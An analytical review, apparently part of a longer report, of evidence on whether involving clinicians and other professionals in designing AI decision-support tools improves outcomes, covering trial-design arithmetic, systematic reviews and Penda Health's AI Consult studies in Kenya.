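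Advocates of codesign also reply that the gap between AI alone and a professional with AI depends on how the two work together. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors worked with a version of GPT-4 that gave its own assessment of a case, compared it with the doctor's and commented on where they disagreed. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they did, against 75% with conventional resources. The paper reports two scores for the AI alone, 87% and 90%, and neither workflow was significantly worse than the AI alone. In radiology, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of a model's advice had a large effect on accuracy. Doctors who saw the standard answer, or a list of possible diagnoses, did not do significantly better than doctors with no AI. Vaccaro and colleagues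 also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they call this analysis exploratory. Professionals should be good at deciding how to divide the work.

None of these trials compared a codesigned tool with one that professionals had no part in designing, so they show that design matters but not who should do it. Supporters of central design can also point to Everett and colleagues' trial, in which the prompt instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. The transcripts suggested that those answers influenced the model anyway. The researchers noticed this because they read the transcripts as part of the trial, but a clinic that wrote the same prompt for itself might never find out.

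### Participation in name only

Sceptics of participation think most of this dispute is irrelevant, because professionals seldom control the decisions in question. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn against "participation-washing", in which organisations use people's involvement to make a project look fairer than it is. They wrote about communities and the users of commercial products, but much of their argument also applies to professionals. They count supplying the labels and corrections that a model learns from as participation, which people often do without pay or any influence over the result. An associate at a law firm who spends a month marking documents as relevant is paid, but may have no more influence over the result than an anonymous online worker.

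Sloane and colleagues also describe how the workshops that cities require before granting planning permission can become a performance, with experts ignoring what people ask for. A hospital that must show a union it has involved nurses would be tempted to do the same. Even sincere consultation loses value as a product spreads beyond the people consulted.

Evidence from clinical projects gives some support to doubts about participation. In the 37 studies that Rambach and colleagues reviewed, developers mostly chose the model and algorithm, even where clinicians helped with data and explanations. Clinicians were rarely involved through several phases of a project, and often joined after the main components were fixed.

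The clinicians who take part may also differ from their colleagues. Only five of the 37 studies reported paying participants or giving them protected time. Where clinicians have to fit workshops around their patients, those who control their timetable and are interested in technology are more likely to come. Suppose 20 of 100 nurses volunteer, and these 20 would act on 70% of alerts from any tool, while their colleagues would act on 40%. After the launch, the hospital would find a gap of 30 percentage points between participants and the rest, and could easily credit it to codesign even if the volunteers had changed nothing.

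Workload and incentives may matter more than design. A nurse who receives 30 alerts in a shift, each needing five minutes, has two and a half hours of extra work however clear the display is. Judges may be blamed if they release a defendant who then commits a crime, but nobody learns which of the defendants they detained would have stayed out of trouble. Helping to design a risk score wouldn't change this incentive to detain.

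Advocates can fairly answer that most of these examples are consultation, and that codesign shouldn't be judged by projects that didn't let professionals make the decisions. But they need to classify each project before its results are known, or they can dismiss any failure as not real codesign. They can also point to cases in which involvement changed the product. In several of the studies that Rambach and colleagues reviewed, clinicians exposed mismatches between developers' assumptions and clinical reasoning, and developers then revised the system's logic or interface. *Power to the People?* (2022), which is critical of much participation, accepts that participatory design improved products somewhat when large US companies used it for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s, although it was very unlikely to empower the participants. A patient may care more about the better product than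 about who was empowered. Workload also depends partly on design, since nurses who control the threshold can reduce 30 alerts to 10, though they can't hire another nurse.

### Green's critique of human oversight

Even real authority may achieve little if people use it badly. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed the official's discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms, but Green argues that most research suggests they can't do so reliably.

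People often reject accurate advice and follow inaccurate advice because they find it hard to tell the two apart. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Training reduces overreliance but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can increase people's trust in an output even when it is wrong. Green thinks the task is partly to blame, since governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than officials, and then ask the same officials to check the predictions.

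Green also objects that oversight rules make poor algorithms look safe and shift the blame for them. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Codesign could be misused in a similar way. A hospital could invite nurses to a single workshop and later tell them that they had approved the tool. Professionals who already answer for a tool's mistakes could take on much more of the blame after being given only a small say in its design.

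However, Green's evidence mostly concerns people who check individual outputs of systems that others designed. Green says that if officials need to override an algorithm often, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Codesign is one way to improve it. Green also calls the limits of oversight an open empirical question and mentions some promising methods, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice. Green cites an evaluation in which staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors of a child welfare tool.

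Green's proposal would require agencies, before using an algorithm, to publish evidence that it is suitable and that any planned oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve its use. Hospitals could ask for the same kind of evidence about codesign.

### Where the three views disagree about facts

Some of the dispute is about fairness, which no trial can settle. Four of the disagreements are factual.

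1. **Does involving professionals improve the tool itself?** Advocates expect it to, supporters of central design expect local changes to lower accuracy, and sceptics expect little difference. Researchers could run the default and codesigned configurations on the same cases and score the outputs before any user sees them.
2. **Does it improve reliance?** Advocates expect participants to follow more right advice and less wrong advice, while sceptics expect workload and incentives to matter more. A fair test would choose the participants by lot from among the volunteers, so that enthusiasm couldn't explain the result.
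3. **Does it improve the detection of errors?** A stake in the tool could help or hinder here, and Green's evidence suggests modest expectations. To find out, researchers need cases in which they already know that the AI is wrong.
4. **Do the gains outlast the project team?** Settings can outlast the staff who chose them, but commitment probably can't. Supporters of central design expect local versions to decay for lack of maintenance, and a study that ends while the original team is still in place can't show whether they are right.

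## How the effect of codesign is studied, and what reviews have found

A trial could settle the factual disagreements between supporters and critics of codesign, but the usual kind can't. Researchers give a tool to one group of professionals and not to another, as in the trial at Penda Health in Nairobi. If the group with the tool makes fewer errors, the tool is better than none. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know that, but the result doesn't show whether involving clinicians in its design made any difference.

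### Why a comparison with no tool is not enough

Suppose that nurses make errors in 20% of cases with no tool and in 17% with the vendor's default configuration. With a codesigned configuration they make errors in 15% of cases if colleagues designed it, and in 14% if they helped to design it themselves. A trial of nurses who helped design their tool against nurses with no tool would find a fall of six percentage points, which is the sum of three differences:

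(20 − 17) + (17 − 15) + (15 − 14) = 6.

The default tool would have produced half of the fall anyway, but the trial measures only the error rates of 20% and 14%. Its result would be the same if the default tool would have cut errors to 12%, in which case codesign made the error rate two percentage points higher. Recruiting more patients wouldn't isolate the effect of codesign, because nobody in the trial used the default tool.

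A hospital could instead switch from the default to a codesigned configuration and compare the months before and after. This compares the right two tools, but other things also change between the two periods. If a hospital had let its nurses reset the threshold of Epic's sepsis model just as COVID-19 arrived, it could easily have attributed the surge in alerts to the new threshold rather than the pandemic.

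### A trial with three arms

A study needs at least three groups to separate the effects of professionals' knowledge from those of their commitment. One group uses the default tool, another uses a codesigned tool it did not help design, and a third uses the same codesigned tool after helping to design it.

| Comparison | What differs | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Default tool against codesigned tool, both with non-participants | The tool | The value of professionals' knowledge |
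| Codesigned tool with non-participants against the same tool with participants | Whether the users had a say | Commitment and understanding |
| Default tool with non-participants against codesigned tool with participants | Both | The whole effect of codesign |

In the example above, knowledge accounts for two points of the gain and commitment for one. If the whole gain came from knowledge, a hospital could let a few nurses design the tool and expect everyone to benefit, but if it came from commitment, the hospital would have to involve most of its nurses and repeat the process as they left.

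To test the effect of taking part in design, researchers would have to choose the participants at random from among the volunteers and account for differences between hospitals. If nurses at one hospital design the tool and nurses at another inherit it, the settings suit the first hospital better, and the inheriting nurses may do worse for that reason alone. Keeping both groups in one hospital solves this, but participants talk to their colleagues and vouch for the tool. Some of their commitment to it then spreads to the comparison group, and the trial understates the effect.

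Participants also spend many hours with the tool before launch, so a difference between the groups could be due to practice unless the other groups get as many hours of training. A fourth group could take part in the design and then receive the default tool, which would show the effect of participation when it doesn't change the tool. The researchers would have to either deceive these nurses about whether their input was used or tell them it wasn't, which would annoy them.

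Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013), in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, recommended testing some features of decision support by comparing the same system with and without the feature. They added that this would be difficult for many of the likely causes of success, such as an institution's culture of quality improvement. Codesign is probably easier to randomise than an institution's culture, but harder than an on-screen feature such as a button.

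### How many hospitals it would take

Such trials would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

cases. For a fall from 20% to 17%, that is about 2,620 cases per arm, which a large hospital might see in a few months.

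This assumes that researchers can assign each case separately. Roshanov (2011) explains why they usually shouldn't in *What makes an effective computerized clinical decision support system?*, a master's thesis on the same trials as the 2013 paper. A doctor who sees the tool's advice for one patient may remember it when treating the next, and doctors in the same practice talk to each other. Trials of decision support therefore do better to assign clinicians, wards or hospitals instead of individual patients, a design called a cluster-randomised trial. Researchers studying codesign have little choice but to do this, because a nurse can't have helped to design the tool for some patients and not for others.

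Cases from one hospital resemble each other, so each adds less information than a case from somewhere new. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures the resemblance. With *m* cases per hospital, the trial needs more cases by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ.

With 200 cases per hospital and a within-hospital correlation of 0.02, the sample size must be multiplied by 1 + 199 × 0.02 = 4.98. This raises the 2,620 cases per arm to about 13,000, which requires about 66 hospitals per arm, or 198 for three arms. Collecting more cases at each hospital helps little. Even 1,000 cases per hospital would only reduce the number of hospitals per arm from 66 to 56.

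A three-point fall is also an optimistic assumption, because that is how much the default tool in the example improved on no tool, and codesign has to improve on a tool that already works. A trial would need about 21,600 cases per arm to detect a fall from 17% to 16%. After allowing for clustering, it would need about 538 hospitals per arm, while a typical codesign project has one.

Running both configurations on the same stored cases would answer part of the question with far fewer resources. The comparison depends only on the cases where one configuration is right and the other is wrong. If the codesigned version is right and the default wrong in 6% of cases, and the reverse is true in 3%, about 780 cases in total are enough to detect the difference. This would test whether professionals' knowledge had improved the advice, but not whether anyone follows it or whether it reaches a nurse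 in time.

This comparison is easier to run in law than in medicine, because documents can be copied and a deteriorating patient can't be assigned to three wards at once. A firm could give associates in all three groups the same 1,000 documents, for which senior lawyers had already settled the answers. The firm would have to pay for work on each document several times, and it would still need enough associates in each group for their individual habits to average out.

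### Participation in clinical AI projects

The October 2026 review by Rambach and colleagues is the most direct survey of how clinical staff take part in developing AI decision support. They screened 4,318 records and included 37 studies. They report no study that compared errors with a codesigned tool to errors with a tool developed without professionals. None of the 37 studies gave systematic evidence from routine care.

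Most of the studies describe consultation. Researchers interviewed clinicians, ran focus groups or watched people try out a prototype, often with a small sample at a single site. In eight studies, the researchers explicitly described their work as codesign, cocreation or participatory design. The reviewers deliberately included projects that only consulted staff, because so few researchers described their methods in stricter terms. Stricter criteria would have left fewer studies in the review, and there is no sign that the reviewers would then have found the missing comparison.

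The reviewers originally meant to record the degree of participation in each study, but dropped the item because studies either didn't report it or would have required a lot of interpretation. As a result, they also couldn't run a weaker test, which is to check whether results were better in studies where clinicians had more power.

In nine studies, joint design appeared to help build trust, and many more reported that feedback had made a tool easier to use or interpret. These benefits are plausible, but more trust does not necessarily mean fewer errors. People who have spent hours working on a prototype with its developers may also be reluctant to say that they distrust it. Without a comparison group, a study can't show how much of the trust came from having a say in the design, from politeness, or from understanding the tool better.

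Rambach and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies, which is normal for a scoping review because its purpose is to map a field. They call for research that compares different levels and forms of participation and tracks adoption, trust and patient outcomes.

### Participation in other workplace software

Researchers have studied users' participation in developing ordinary software for much longer. He and King combined 82 empirical studies and judged participation "minimally-to-moderately beneficial", with larger effects on attitudes and behaviour than on productivity. They also compared their results with a meta-analysis of employees' participation in management generally, and found that the effects on attitudes were similar but the effects on productivity were smaller in software.

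He and King suspected that much of the effect on attitudes came from academics and consultants emphasizing participation. People who have heard that good projects involve their users may think better of a project that does.

They advise organisations that mainly want people to accept a system to design participation so that people feel psychologically involved, and those that want productivity to use participation to give developers the knowledge they lack. This closely fits the distinction between knowledge and commitment. A hospital that holds a workshop for all its nurses may be pursuing acceptance when it needs three experienced nurses to spend a month correcting the training labels.

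In *Understanding the Influence of User Participation and Involvement on System Success*, Abelein and Paech (2013) also distinguish "participation", meaning users' activities during development, from "involvement", meaning the importance and personal relevance of the system to a user. A lawyer who attends every meeting about a new tool but doesn't care about it is participating without being involved. Most of the surveys and earlier reviews they analysed found that participation and involvement were associated with system success, though some older work had contradictory results.

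The studies defined success in many ways, including user satisfaction, ease of use, amount of use, the quality of the system and its data, and finishing on time and within budget. A tool can do well on all of these while the professional using it makes the wrong decision. The correlations between participation and success have other possible explanations. A well-funded project can afford both workshops and good programmers. When the same person reports on both participation and success, liking the finished system may lead them to remember having had more influence over it than they did.

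### Trials in which developers consulted local users

Trials of decision support offer stronger evidence. Each compared a tool with no tool, but the tools differed, so reviewers can check whether tools with a particular feature succeeded more often than the rest. Roshanov and colleagues did this for 162 randomised trials found in searches up to January 2010. They counted a tool as effective if it significantly improved either what clinicians did or how patients fared, judged by the trial's main outcome or, if there were several, by at least half of them. Of the 162 tools, 94 (58%) were effective.

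One feature in Roshanov's thesis is close to codesign: whether the developers had consulted local users when creating the recommendations. Roshanov expected this to help, because practitioners may find outside recommendations unsuitable for their patients and may be more willing to follow advice they helped to write. When Roshanov asked the researchers who ran the original trials to choose the features most likely to make a tool succeed, they also favoured consulting local users.

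In these trials, tools worked about equally often whether or not developers consulted local users. The percentages in the thesis correspond to 30 trials with consultation, in which 18 tools worked (60%), and 132 other trials, in which 76 worked (58%). The odds ratio, which compares the odds of success with and without consultation and equals 1 if there is no association, was 1.11. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.49 to 2.48, so the data are compatible with consultation halving the odds of success or more than doubling them.

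This is the closest the large reviews come to a direct answer, but the evidence is weak. It concerns consultation, and is of little use for predicting what happens when users have a binding vote. The figure is not adjusted for other differences between the trials. Many reports probably also failed to mention that developers had consulted users. Roshanov counted some features as absent when reports didn't mention them, and the thesis records a yes or no on consultation for all 162 trials, which suggests that unreported consultation was recorded as a no. If many of the 132 had in fact consulted users, the true difference could be larger. Still, if consultation had been decisive, the gap should have been more than two percentage points.

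### Developers who test their own tools

Who ran the trial mattered much more. Tools were more likely to succeed when their own developers evaluated them, with an odds ratio of 4.35 (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 11.44) after adjustment for other features. A developer was an author on 90% of the successful trials and 68% of the unsuccessful ones. Because 58% of all the tools worked, this implies a success rate of about 65% when developers took part in the evaluation and about 30% when they didn't.

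Roshanov and colleagues offer several explanations. Developers may be less likely to publish disappointing results and more likely to overstate good ones. They may also design trials better able to detect a benefit. But part of the advantage may be real, because developers know best how their system works and how to fit it to clinicians' decisions.

This is a serious problem for research on codesign because the team that organises the codesign usually also tests the result. For example, a reviewer might compare 100 codesigned tools, all evaluated by their own teams, with 100 other tools, half of them evaluated by outsiders. If teams report success for 65% of their own tools and outsiders report success for 30% of the tools they test, the reviewer would find that about 65 of the codesigned tools worked and about 48 of the others, even if codesign had no effect.

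Codesign can also lead users to evaluate their own work. A nurse might choose the alert threshold, for example, and later review patient charts to decide which alerts were right. Outside evaluators who don't know which configuration produced which alert would avoid this problem, but they would cost more and know less about the ward. A few projects also have financial conflicts of interest. In four of the 37 studies that Rambach and colleagues reviewed, several authors had direct ties to the company developing the tool, for example as shareholders, employees or directors.

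The explanation that developers understand their tools better is partly an argument for codesign. If knowing the tool and the decision it supports makes an evaluation succeed, clinicians who help to build the tool should bring some of that advantage to the ward. The 162 trials can't separate this explanation from biased reporting, but an outside team could do so by testing a codesigned tool after its developers had left.

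### Comparing two versions of the same tool

In Roshanov and colleagues' analysis, the feature most strongly associated with success was requiring clinicians to give a reason for rejecting advice. Tools that did this had 11.23 times the odds of success of tools that didn't. The confidence interval was wide, from 1.98 to 63.72, because few trials had tested the feature. The thesis's percentages correspond to 22 such trials, of which 20 succeeded. If two of those 20 had failed, the unadjusted odds ratio would have dropped from 8.9 to 4.0.

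In 2018, Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, in *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*, took the more direct approach of collecting 66 trials that compared two versions of decision support. (Roshanov was a co-author.) Their main measure was the change in how often clinicians followed recommended practice. They adjusted it for the starting point:

(new version after − old version after) − (new version before − old version before).

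Suppose adherence rises from 60% to 70% on wards with a codesigned tool and from 50% to 58% on wards with the default. The final gap is 12 points, but 10 of those were there at the start, so the codesigned tool accounts for only 2. Starting differences matter in studies of codesign because the keenest wards are likely to volunteer.

Requiring clinicians to respond to the advice made little or no difference. One trial that measured a baseline found a gain of 0.1 percentage points, and three that did not had a median loss of two points. Van de Velde and colleagues give two likely reasons why this conflicts with earlier reviews: the reviews included different trials, and tools that require a reason for overrides may share other features that explain their success.

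The head-to-head evidence is also thin, with only four trials on this feature, and the reviewers rated their certainty as low. Of all 66 trials, 43 had a high risk of bias. Direct comparison is still the better method, and in these trials it showed no sign of an association that had been far stronger than any reviewers have reported for user participation. That is a good reason not to rely on the positive correlations in surveys of workplace software, or to read much into the odds ratio of 1.11 for consulting local users.

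Getting clinicians to follow more of a tool's advice does not always improve care. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of an alert about prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that interacts with it. Prescribers could get past the alert only by confirming a particular diagnosis or phoning the pharmacist. They dropped the order in 57% of cases, compared with 13% when a pharmacist phoned them instead. The investigators stopped the trial because four patients had waited too long for drugs they needed. The alert increased adherence, but it also made it harder for prescribers to reject advice that was wrong for a particular patient.

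The 66 trials tested 14 kinds of difference between versions of a tool, but not differences in who designed it. Professionals could influence some of the 14. Showing advice automatically instead of on request had the largest effect, a median gain of 22.2 points in three trials, and tailoring advice more closely to the patient added 6.2 points in one trial. A vendor could learn from the review, without codesign, that advice should appear automatically. Tailoring is more likely to depend on what local staff know about their patients and records.

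Other trials tested something close to active deployment by comparing decision support with and without added measures aimed at professionals, such as educational sessions or the backing of respected colleagues. In the three trials that measured a baseline, the median gain from the added measures was 4.8 points, but the middle half of results ranged from a loss of 3.9 to a gain of 10.8. A codesign project that also trains staff and recruits respected colleagues to back the tool could therefore gain a few points from those efforts alone. The reviewers found that each of the features made little or no difference to patients' health, except possibly more closely tailored advice.

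### Whether professionals use the tool

Commitment should show up first in how often people use a tool. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, found that only 55 of 443 otherwise suitable trials of decision support that clinicians were free to ignore reported how often clinicians used it. In those 55, clinicians used it on 34.2% of possible occasions on average, though the rate varied enormously between trials. In trials that counted clinicians instead of occasions, about two-thirds of clinicians had used the tool at least once.

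Kouri and colleagues also recorded 52 features, including whether each team had consulted local users during planning or implementation. That feature does not appear in their final statistical model, although there is clearly room for commitment to increase use. Two others were significantly associated with more use: a formal check on whether the patient data the tool needed were available and reliable, and an effort to remove further obstacles to the behaviour the tool was meant to encourage, such as the cost of a medicine.

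Clinicians could help with both by pointing out which readings staff enter late or which drug patients can't afford, but so could a competent data analyst and a pharmacist. If the association is causal, the benefit comes from finding and fixing the problem, and codesign is one way to find it. Kouri and colleagues call their method exploratory, and in 48 of the 55 trials the developers were among the authors, which is a common weakness.

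All of these trials predate modern language models. Clinicians may well use today's tools more readily, since they can ask questions and get answers about the patient in front of them. Recent reviews, such as the 2026 analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, compare people who have AI with people who don't, or with AI alone. Those comparisons can show whether a professional should use AI for a task, but not whether professionals should help configure the tool.

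### A trial that randomised codesign

At least one randomized trial has tested codesign itself, though not for an AI tool. In the CORE trial (Palmer and colleagues, 2021), people with severe mental illness, their carers and staff worked together to improve community mental health services in Victoria, Australia. Teams started at different times in a random order (a stepped-wedge design), so those still waiting served as the comparison. Scores on the main measure, a personal recovery questionnaire that 287 service users answered, were similar with and without codesign.

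This is only one trial, and it tested a different kind of codesign, in which patients helped improve a service instead of software. Scores on a recovery questionnaire may also change slowly after a service changes. But the result counts against the assumption that codesign must help the people it is meant to serve. The waiting teams carried on as before, so the trial lacked a useful comparison with teams whose managers improved the service on their own.

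A group of hospitals could adapt the method to an AI tool. All their wards would start with the vendor's default configuration, then design their own in an order chosen by lottery. Because every ward would eventually get a turn, it should be easier to recruit nurses and satisfy their unions. The vendor would have to keep the underlying model unchanged throughout, or the later wards would be using a better model as well as their own settings. That may be hard to arrange, since vendors now update models every few months.

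## Language model tools developed with clinicians

Penda Health, the chain of clinics in Nairobi, has one of the most detailed records of a language model tool, AI Consult, that clinicians helped to shape and then used with real patients. Four studies of the tool's two versions document what Penda changed after watching clinicians use it, how error rates differed between clinicians with and without it, and how clinicians responded to good and bad advice. None of the studies compared AI Consult with a similar tool designed without clinicians.

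Penda's 16 clinics record more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer. These officers have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, and they diagnose and prescribe without a doctor in the room. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, describes a typical use of AI Consult in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). Njeri thought a four-month-old with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold until the tool flagged a raised heart rate. Njeri then listened to the infant's heart and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect.

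### A button that clinicians often left alone

Penda launched version 1 in February 2024. Clinicians had to request advice by pressing a button in the patient's electronic record and choosing the kind of feedback they wanted. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote the response. After clinicians complained that the full answers were too long for a busy clinic, Penda added a one-paragraph summary. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that the summary accounted for 61% of uses over eight months, compared with 15% for the full answer.

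Estimates of how often clinicians pressed the button vary. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) reported a figure of about 60% of visits in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Obong’o and colleagues found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over the eight months and averaged 21.7%. The counts cover different periods and kinds of visit, but 60% looks more like a peak than an average.

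In Park (2025), *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics*, Penda's chief medical officer, Robert Korom, said use was low because clinicians didn't always have time to read the text and often felt they didn't need it. The second reason is more worrying, because a clinician who is confident but wrong has no reason to press the button, so a tool that runs only on request will miss some of the errors it could most usefully catch. Clinicians also told Obong’o and colleagues that the tool sometimes recommended medicines that aren't available in Kenya and had mistaken a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

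Penda audited 100 early cases itself and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. In a later review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of Kenyan doctors examine 1,469 visits in which clinicians had requested the full answer. The panel judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), but follow-up found no patient harmed by it. At a true rate of 7.8%, the chance of Penda finding no harmful advice in 99 cases would have been about one in 3,000, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards or looked at different kinds of answer. Clinicians using the tool gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the answers they rated.

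They were also poor at telling which advice to take. By the safety review's count, they acted on 58% of the harmful advice, at least in part, but only 22% of the beneficial advice. This may be because the harmful advice was often easier to follow. Agweyu and colleagues audited the cases that reviewers had flagged as major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can follow that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually means changing the plan. If this explanation is right, the tool failed to correct some errors but did not cause them.

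### What testing with clinicians changed

Version 2, which Penda introduced in January 2025, runs in the background of every visit. When the clinician finishes typing in certain fields of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the model the notes written so far. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red means a safety problem and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but does not have to follow.

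Penda first planned to check the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. Testing showed that this was too late, because by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and it was awkward to take it back. Penda tried several other triggers before deciding to run the check when a clinician leaves a field in the notes. Testing also exposed a looping fault, in which acknowledging one red alert triggered another check of the unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert.

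The thresholds needed similar adjustment. Penda set them mainly by putting examples of red, yellow and green cases into the prompt. It made missing vital signs a red alert, because a clinician can't choose tests or reach a diagnosis safely without them. Early versions also showed red when parts of the patient's history were missing. Korom and colleagues thought these alerts reasonable, but following them would have required clinicians to change their note-taking too drastically, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. Clinicians would probably have learned to dismiss the stricter alerts, though a supporter of central design could object that Penda lowered the tool's standard to fit existing habits.

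The first interface had only red pop-ups. Penda added the yellow bell to flag less serious problems without interrupting clinicians, and the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was still coming. After launch, staff watched clinicians at work in every clinic and found that the tool slowed down badly as more people used it at once. Engineers rewrote the code to bring the average response time under three seconds. Penda had already chosen GPT-4o partly for its speed, because even better advice would be useless if it came after the clinician's decision.

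These changes support the argument that professionals know things developers don't, especially about when a decision becomes hard to reverse. Yet some of the improvements didn't depend on that knowledge, since server logs could have revealed the delay and earlier trials had already favoured automatic advice. Local instructions can also cause problems. While developing version 1, Penda's technology team found that very extensive instructions made the model's answers less flexible and less accurate, and the safety review gives an example of advice that reflected the wording of the prompt instead of the patient's needs.

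Korom and colleagues describe this process as codesign with front-line clinicians. Penda's clinical quality team wrote the specification and worked with its IT team and the vendor of its records system, so senior clinicians had power over the design. The clinical officers who would use the tool tested it, answered surveys and joined discussions, but the published account doesn't describe them voting on a threshold or approving a release. Their role was closer to consultation than codesign, though Penda responded quickly to their feedback. Clinical leadership alone doesn't guarantee a good fit, since clinicians also led the development of version 1, which didn't suit the way their colleagues worked.

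### Fewer errors than with no tool

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics and compared them with colleagues who worked without it. For the comparison group, the software ran in a "shadow mode" that recorded what the model would have advised without showing it to anyone. The study reports 39,849 visits, but the two groups in its table add up to 39,579.

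A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits at Penda without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main part of the study, from 1 March, the panel found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%) than those without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

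Those standards were somewhat unreliable, since two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference look smaller, so it doesn't account for the result. A bigger worry is that the physicians could see only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for colleagues without it. A clinician who had always told patients when to come back, but started writing it down only after getting the tool, would seem to have improved.

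Visits were also longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it, which would add about an hour and 40 minutes to a day with 30 patients. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of the patients.

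OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study, helped analyse and report it, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. OpenAI says it also advised on the tool's further development. Of the 18 authors, 17 worked for Penda or OpenAI. The raters did not know who had the tool, which protects against some kinds of bias but not against everything that tends to make developers' own evaluations more favourable.

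### The induction month and the coaching that followed

February 2025 was an induction period, when clinicians had initial training but no organised encouragement. In March, Penda began active deployment, in which respected colleagues in each clinic coached clinicians individually and managers praised those who used the tool well. Korom and colleagues present the larger effect in the second period as evidence that active deployment helped.

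| Type of error | Reduction in induction month | Reduction during active deployment |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Each figure compares clinicians who had the tool with those who didn't, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Three of the four reductions grew, but the intervals overlap. A rough calculation from the intervals suggests that, if the tool's effect had stayed the same, a gap between the periods at least as large as the one observed would still arise about 7% of the time for treatment errors and 18% for diagnostic errors. The growth is plausible, but the ratings alone don't firmly establish it.

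Penda's own measure of compliance shows a clearer change. A visit is "left in red" if the model's last response on any part of it was red, which usually means the clinician had not dealt with the problem. At the start, 35–40% of visits were left in red, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. By the end, the share had dropped to 20% among clinicians with the tool and was still about 40% among those without it.

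Several things besides coaching changed between February and April. Clinicians had weeks of practice with the tool and were learning to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in their group and stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Penda had also made the tool faster and revised its prompts and thresholds during the induction month. Before those changes, clinicians could not count on seeing its alerts. In one visit that month, the tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a new respiratory assessment for an infant, who later died. Penda could not determine whether the clinician had seen them.

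The comparison group helps rule out changes that affected everyone, such as a different mix of illnesses in March. It can't separate the effects of practice, repairs and coaching, because only the clinicians with the tool experienced any of them. Penda could have isolated the effect of coaching by freezing the software and offering coaching to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians with the tool.

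Poor alerts may explain the result for investigations. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits left in red for diagnosis, compared with 21% of those left in green. For investigations, the rates were 29% in red and 31% in green, so the colour was almost no guide to whether the clinician had ordered the right tests. Coaching clinicians to follow those alerts would probably not help.

The left-in-red rate also has a drawback as a target, because it discourages clinicians from disagreeing with alerts that are wrong. Penda sent clinicians their own rates and showed how they ranked against their peers. A clinician who rightly rejects a red alert gets a worse score, as does one who ignores a correct alert. One clinician complained that the tool showed red for prescribing an injection even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Rewarding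 clinicians for clearing red alerts can still reduce errors if the alerts are mostly right.

### Better decisions, but no clear benefit to patients

A randomised trial followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without version 2, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The trial again compared a tool with no tool. The Gates Foundation funded it, and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

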